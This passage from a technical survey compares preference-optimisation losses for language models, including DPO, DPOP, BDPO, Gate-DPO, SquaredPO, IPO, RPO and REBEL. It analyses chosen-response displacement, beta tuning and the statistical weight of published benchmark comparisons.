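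**DPOP**, or DPO-Positive, adds a penalty inside the logistic function when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. The penalty multiplies the chosen gradient by $1+\lambda$ relative to the rejected one, and has no effect while the chosen response stays above the reference. Cho and colleagues object that the DPOP loss can still approach zero when only the rejected response's probability falls. In their language-model run, though, DPOP raised the chosen response's probability and kept the policy close to the reference. In the maths tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues, DPOP scored 44.9%, compared with 43.1% for IPO and 41.0% for DPO.

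**Cal-DPO** adds a term that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. This pushes up the chosen response's probability when its reward falls too far below its target, whatever the margin. Cal-DPO scored 43.6% in the same maths tests.

### Bounding or gating the rejected term

Cho and colleagues attribute displacement to the dominance of rejected responses. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected probability contains $1/\pi(y_l)$, which grows very large as $\pi(y_l)$ approaches zero, and they conclude that the updates are unbounded. This doesn't follow for a softmax, because the derivative of $\pi(y_l)$ with respect to a logit contains a factor of $\pi(y_l)$ that cancels the $1/\pi(y_l)$. The gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities still have equal and opposite coefficients.

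Their other argument is more convincing. A probability can't rise above 1 but can keep falling towards zero. If the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.30, its log-ratio can never exceed 1.2, so at $\beta=0.1$ nearly all of a large margin has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. This limit matters less for a long response with a log-probability of −120, which can rise by up to 120.

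Bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference probabilities. The margin becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\big(mt+1-m\big).$$

At $m=0.5$, lowering the rejected response's probability can contribute at most 0.69 to this margin. The rest must come from raising the chosen response's probability. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-m$ of its reference probability, or half at $m=0.5$. This bound may not hold for every pair in a dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

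The bound takes effect quickly for long responses. When the rejected log-ratio reaches −8, as in the running example, $t$ is 0.0003 and the rejected gradient's coefficient is about 1/3,000 of the chosen gradient's. From then on, BDPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as the chosen log-ratio grows. It therefore loses much of DPO's ability to learn from what is wrong with the rejected response.

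Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO has the best score in every column, but the table is weak evidence for the order of the methods. Each configuration was run only once, and with 541 prompts the sampling error is around two points at these scores.

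Gate-DPO reduces the rejected term only after the rejected response has become very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi define a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(\alpha(q-\tau)\big)$$

and multiply the rejected log-ratio by it. One version takes $q$ to be the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and another uses the 10th percentile. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

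With the first version's default settings, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$, the gate is one half when the geometric mean is 0.10. For the 200-token rejected response in the running example, that is a log-probability of −460. At −108, the gate would still be almost fully open. In the second version, $\tau$ is 0.005, so the gate cannot fall below 0.44.

Gating also increases the pair weight, because shrinking the rejected term makes the policy's margin appear smaller. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the chosen log-ratio is 0 and the rejected one is −50. DPO gives both gradients a weight of 0.007. A gate of 0.44 raises the chosen weight to 0.10 and the rejected weight to 0.044. The balance improves, but the push against the rejected response is more than six times as strong as without the gate, so the name "gate" is slightly misleading for the second version.

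The table shows the average changes in log-probability in the Pythia test. "Unrelated" responses belong to neither side of the pair. DPO-Shift, another baseline, reduces the rejected term by the same coefficient for all pairs.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
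| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

IPO and the first gated version are the most useful comparison because they reached the same margin. Gating raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2.1 more than IPO did, and lowered that of unrelated responses much less. However, IPO achieved most of gating's improvement over DPO in the chosen log-probability without changing the balance between the gradients.

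Gate-DPO made the chosen response more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. DPO's effect ranged from a fall of 11.9 to a rise of 1.1, so DPO doesn't always make the chosen response less likely. Judges preferred responses from the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

### Changing the divergence

DPO's implicit reward comes from the KL penalty. Replacing the KL divergence changes that reward and can therefore change the balance between the gradients. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider penalties of the form

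$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

The KL divergence corresponds to $\phi(t)=t\log t$, which is smallest at $t=1/e\approx 0.37$. But the divergence itself is smallest when every ratio $t$ is 1, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also corresponds to an objective that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside, any optimal policy for that objective gives every dataset response at most 37% of its reference probability. To avoid this, they require $\phi$ to have its minimum at $t\ge1$, and call such functions displacement-resistant. They prove that this condition is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A fall to 37% lowers the log-probability by only 1, so it doesn't by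 itself explain the fall of 11.9 in the Pythia test.

The SquaredPO loss uses $\phi(t)=\frac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and isn't convex. The implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$. When the chosen response loses probability, its gradient coefficient grows, which counteracts further decreases.

The new reward peaks at $t=e$, so the gradient also lowers the chosen response's probability once it exceeds about 2.7 times its value under the reference policy. A 300-token response reaches that point when each token becomes about 0.33% more likely. If a rejected response passes the same point, perhaps through updates on other pairs, SquaredPO raises its probability further.

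Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for up to four passes over the data. They compared the results with the model before training and with χPO, the method with the $\chi^2$ penalty from the previous section.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO win rate | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
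| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO still lowered the probability of the chosen responses, but much less than DPO did. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each later pass, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but its win rate never rose far above 50%, so it may have changed the model very little. Both methods used settings chosen for DPO, including $\beta=0.01$. At that value, if the chosen response's probability doesn't change, SquaredPO's pair weight falls to 0.01 when the rejected response becomes 100 times less likely, a log-ratio of about −4.6. DPO's weight doesn't fall that far until the rejected response's log-ratio is about −460. A DPO run with a much larger $\beta$ would be a fairer test of whether the new divergence does more than restrain the model more strongly.

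### Removing similar pairs

Filtering removes pairs whose gradients are likely to conflict, without changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than training on the full dataset with a supervised term added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but with more pairs the refusal rate fell again. DPO also avoided displacement on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models.

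The filter removed most of the data, and it changed more than the similarity of the responses. The pairs it kept were more likely to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, which is the comparison the training was meant to teach. Most of the pairs it removed differed little in this respect. The improvement could therefore come partly from larger reward gaps and clearer labels. CHES is also computed from the model's hidden states, so the pairs to remove for one model may be useful for another.

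### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

The best KL-penalised policy can give the chosen response less probability than the reference policy does, as with the middle response in the earlier three-response example. If that response is paired with the worst one and chosen, displacement would occur even at the exact optimum. The same may apply to the delta-learning experiment, where both responses came from models weaker than the policy, so moving away from both could improve it.

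A fall in the chosen response's probability is also harmless when the probability moves to other good responses. Most open-ended prompts have many acceptable answers, so a policy doesn't need to reproduce a particular one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why preference training often improves general instruction following despite displacement. In the test by Pipano and colleagues, DPO and SquaredPO scored almost equally on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench after one training pass, although DPO had lowered the probability of the chosen responses more.

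The risk is greater when good responses are rare or when the main alternative is the behaviour that training should prevent. For example, a maths problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones, and a model that stops refusing an unsafe request will often comply. The chosen log-probability doesn't show whether a drop is harmful, but we can find out where the probability went by sampling from the trained policy and scoring the responses.

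## Controlled comparisons of the losses

A fair comparison of two losses uses the same preference pairs and starting model for both, and tunes $\beta$ separately for each. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 come close to meeting these conditions. All four found that several losses perform about equally well when tuned, but their results for the squared loss conflict. The two 2024 studies are now dated, and all four used models much less capable than the current frontier.

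### Six losses over a range of β

Tang and colleagues took an existing set of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and replaced the labels with those of an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. They also used this model to judge the trained policies, which were much smaller T5 models, so training and evaluation used the same standard. For each of the six classification losses and each value of $\beta$, they trained at two learning rates for 20,000 steps. They tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps by comparing it with a policy trained online against the judge.

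Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The best win rates were similar across losses and occurred at similar KL divergences, but not at the same $\beta$. The squared and truncated quadratic losses peaked near $\beta=1$ and most of the others near 10. However, in a separate breakdown, the logistic loss, which DPO uses, had its best overall results near 1, so the tenfold difference may not apply to DPO.

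The earlier Taylor expansion predicts only a factor of two between the logistic and squared losses and no difference between the exponential and squared losses. The losses' tails seem to predict the differences better, as they did for the KL divergence at large $\beta$.

The sweep can rule out large differences between the losses but not small ones. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. The prompts also came from the training set. Tang and colleagues estimated each loss's peak as the 90th percentile of its scores during training. The exponential loss came out slightly ahead, but they note that the lead may not be statistically significant.

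A second test used the original human labels. A prompted PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries from each policy with those of the fine-tuned starting model. Almost every loss now did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were again similar. Direct comparisons between the losses at $\beta=0.1$ were roughly even. The best $\beta$ was lower than before for most losses, although the task was the same. The labels, the judge and the comparison model had all changed, so the cause is unclear. A good $\beta$ from one paper is therefore only a starting point for another experiment, even with the same loss and the same kind of text.

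### What happens when training continues

Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses on the same summarisation task, in the T5 runs that also gave their curvature estimates. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for each loss. The logistic loss did best at 0.1. The squared loss's results did not differ significantly between the three values, and the main comparison uses 0.5. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the policies' summaries with the starting model's for quality and conciseness.

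DPO and IPO improved at a similar rate at first. Both peaked at around 2,000 steps, after which DPO collapsed while IPO stayed near its best level for the rest of the run. Agarwal and colleagues plot these results with 95% error bands and conclude that IPO's squared loss performs significantly better.

The margins of 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO come from the end of these runs, long after DPO's best checkpoint. By then, both losses had lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, IPO mildly and DPO steeply. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this fall caused DPO's collapse. That is plausible, but the fall and the collapse could also be separate effects of training for too long. A DPO run with an added supervised term would help distinguish these explanations, because the term would keep the chosen log-probability up without changing the logistic part of the loss.

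The experiment also ran each loss without a reference policy. Under the squared loss, keeping the reference policy gave consistently better summaries. Under the logistic loss, it made no visible difference when each version was compared with the starting model. When the two logistic versions were compared with each other, the judge slightly preferred the one without a reference policy early on, but strongly preferred the one with it (DPO) after about 5,000 steps. Both were poor by then, so the later preference is weak evidence for choosing DPO.

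Someone who tests checkpoints regularly and keeps the best one would gain less from the squared loss than these curves suggest. The squared loss is more useful when there is no reliable way to decide when to stop training. The tuning may also have disadvantaged the logistic loss, because its best $\beta$ was the lowest value tried and a lower one might have given a higher peak.

### Known rewards

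Human labels make it hard to tell whether a method failed to learn the preferences or learned the errors in the labels. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using the reward model from their reward-hacking test as the true judge. They started from the same two sizes of Llama 3, fine-tuned on 100,000 example responses. For each of 120,000 prompts from real chat users, the starting model generated several responses. The highest-scoring one became the chosen response and a random one became the rejected response.

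The study compared DPO, SimPO, two versions of RPO and KTO, but not IPO. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) is a 2024 method that learns from individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the judge scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's. "Chat" is a set of 1,024 held-out prompts from the same source as the training data. "AlpacaEval" is that benchmark's 805 prompts, scored here by the same judge.

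| Offline method | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| KTO | 65.8 ± 3.0 | 62.8 ± 1.7 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs with 95% intervals. DPO, SimPO and the KL version of RPO are too close to rank at this size. At 70B, where each figure comes from a single run, DPO is ahead on both sets of prompts, but its 3.0-point lead over the KL version of RPO on chat prompts is not much larger than ordinary variation between runs. For example, an 8B DPO run elsewhere in the study, with nominally the same design, scored 68.0% on chat prompts, 2.5 points below the average in the table. KTO and the squared version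 of RPO trail DPO by larger amounts, especially at 70B.

The two versions of RPO provide the cleanest comparison of loss functions in the study. They used the same pairs and the same scores, but one measured the distance between the margin and the target with a squared error and the other with a KL divergence. The KL version's win rate was higher by 5.8 and 10.0 points at 8B and by 6.6 and 7.2 points at 70B. Errors in the reward scores can't explain this, because the scores came from the judge itself. The use of win rates can't explain it either, because the KL version also raised the average reward more on the 8B chat prompts, by 0.21 compared with 0.16.

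Using the exact size of each reward gap also gave no measurable advantage over using only the order of the responses. DPO, which uses only the order, did as well as the KL version of RPO. One possible reason is that tuning favoured a large reward scale $s$, which makes the KL version nearly the same loss as DPO. Training on four responses per prompt instead of two didn't help significantly either. With the squared distance, it lowered the 8B model's win rate on chat prompts from 63.3% to 60.1% but raised the 70B model's from 72.1% to 76.1%.

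Sun and colleagues also tracked MT-Bench scores during training. The scores fluctuated so much that they showed hardly any trend, while the average reward and win rate clearly rose. Ranking losses by differences of a few hundredths of a point on MT-Bench is therefore unlikely to be informative.

### REBEL and DPO on the same pairs

REBEL also uses a squared distance to the reward gap, yet it did slightly better than DPO in the Llama 3 experiment by Gao and colleagues. In that experiment, DPO trained on the same pairs of best and worst responses as REBEL's first round.

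| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 | 8.11 |
| REBEL, first round | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 | 8.13 |
| REBEL, second round | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 8.07 |
| REBEL, third round | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 | 8.01 |

REBEL's first round beat DPO by 3.4 points on length-controlled win rate but by only 0.2 points on raw win rate, which suggests that REBEL's answers were shorter. The table has no error estimates. With 805 prompts, a win rate in this range has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, so even the larger lead is weak evidence. The two losses scored nearly the same on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

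The later rounds trained on new responses from the updated policy, so they don't belong in the offline comparison. They raised the raw win rate but lowered the Arena-Hard score by more than four points. Gao and colleagues suspect that the policy had overfitted to the training prompts.

The same paper reports much larger gains for REBEL in a differently designed experiment on summarising Reddit posts. DPO trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, while REBEL generated its own summaries throughout training and scored them with a reward model. The researchers also ran an iterative version of DPO that trained on fresh summaries labelled by the reward model. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each policy with human-written ones.

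| Pythia model | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.7% | 47.2% | 55.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 53.7% | 63.1% | 70.2% |

For the larger model, REBEL led offline DPO by 16.5 points. Moving DPO to fresh, reward-labelled samples accounted for 9.4 of those points, and changing the loss accounted for the other 7.1. For the smaller model, the two parts were 4.5 and 7.9 points. The squared distance did well in these runs, but the results are evidence about online training. The full 16.5 points do not measure the advantage of one offline loss over another.

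### Why the squared loss wins in one study and loses in another

"Squared loss" covers quite different training set-ups in these four studies.

| Set-up | Target for $\beta\rho$ | Pairs | $\beta$ | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO in the six-loss sweep | 1 | existing summaries, relabelled by the judge | best near 1 | 90th percentile during training |
| IPO in the long summarisation runs | 1 | existing summaries, human preferences | 0.5 | the whole curve |
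| RPO with squared distance | reward gap | best against random | 0.003 to 0.1 | best checkpoint on validation prompts |
| REBEL's first round | reward gap | best against worst of five | $10^{-6}$ | after the round |

Squared RPO and IPO have different targets, so squared RPO's poor result is not evidence against IPO. None of the four studies trained models with both losses on the same preference pairs, so the effect of the target remains untested.

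The choice of $\beta$ is the most thoroughly tested explanation for differences between the losses. In the sweep by Tang and colleagues, the differences in peak performance nearly disappeared when each loss had its own best $\beta$. A comparison at one fixed $\beta$ could favour either loss.

The studies' results differ less if we compare the best checkpoint of each run. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, much of IPO's advantage appeared after DPO had peaked. Sun and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward on validation prompts, which would hide a later collapse. Their runs were also short, since one pass over 120,000 pairs with a batch size of 256 takes 469 steps. If the six-loss sweep used the batch size of 32 reported for the other runs in that paper, it processed 640,000 pairs in 20,000 steps. The longer run gives a loss without a finite target more time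 to cause damage. The summarisation curves support this explanation, but none of these studies extended the RPO comparison to many passes to see whether DPO would collapse there too.

**The reward scale.** For the squared distance, Sun and colleagues fixed $s$ at 1 and tuned only $\beta$. DPO's 70.5% win rate came with a rise of only 0.22 in the average reward, so the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair probably differed by a few tenths of a point. A gap of 0.3 gives a target margin of 3 at $\beta=0.1$ and 100 at $\beta=0.003$. At the upper end of the tuning range for $\beta$, training could therefore reach the target on many pairs and start to penalise overshooting. In REBEL's first round, $\beta$ was too small for this to happen, and the tuning range for RPO didn't include values that small. A run with a much smaller $\beta$ would show whether the finite targets were limiting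 the squared version's performance.

**Selection of pairs.** Pairing the best response with the worst gives larger and more consistent score gaps than pairing it with a random one. If a prompt has five responses whose scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the gap between the best and the worst averages 2.3 standard deviations and varies by about 37% of that average. The gap between the best and a random one of the other four averages 1.5 standard deviations and varies by about 65%. Because the squared distance puts no cap on a pair's initial weight, a few large-gap pairs can dominate much more easily when the rejected response is random. This could explain why the squared distance did worse under Sun and colleagues' pairing but not under Gao and colleagues', but none of the four studies varied only the pairing.

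The more recent results already described are inconclusive. IPO looked weaker than DPO in Rho's experiment and on AlpacaEval 2 in Pang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, but stronger in the maths tests by Sun, Liu and colleagues. Each of the three papers used the older losses as baselines for its own method, so there was less reason to tune them carefully than in a study of the losses themselves.

### Differences between losses and differences between datasets

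Changing the responses often has a larger effect than changing a well-tuned loss. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of offline DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, sampling new responses from the latest policy before each round. The win rate on chat prompts rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0%. No offline loss in their single-round comparison came close to beating DPO by 15 points.

The choice of prompts also affected win rates. When Sun and colleagues trained DPO on synthetic prompts instead of real ones, its win rate fell from 70.5% to 67.3% on chat prompts but rose from 71.6% to 73.3% on AlpacaEval. These changes are about as large as the differences between DPO, SimPO and the KL version of RPO at 8B.

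Gao and colleagues cite a length-controlled win rate of about 28% on AlpacaEval 2 for DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original pairs. In their own experiment, which used the starting model's responses and new reward scores, DPO scored 44.9%. This 17-point difference is five times REBEL's lead over DPO when both were trained on the same pairs, but the two DPO results come from separate papers and other settings may have differed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the loss fixed and sampled fresh responses at every step, which raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3.1 8B model from 53.2% with offline DPO to 83.1%.
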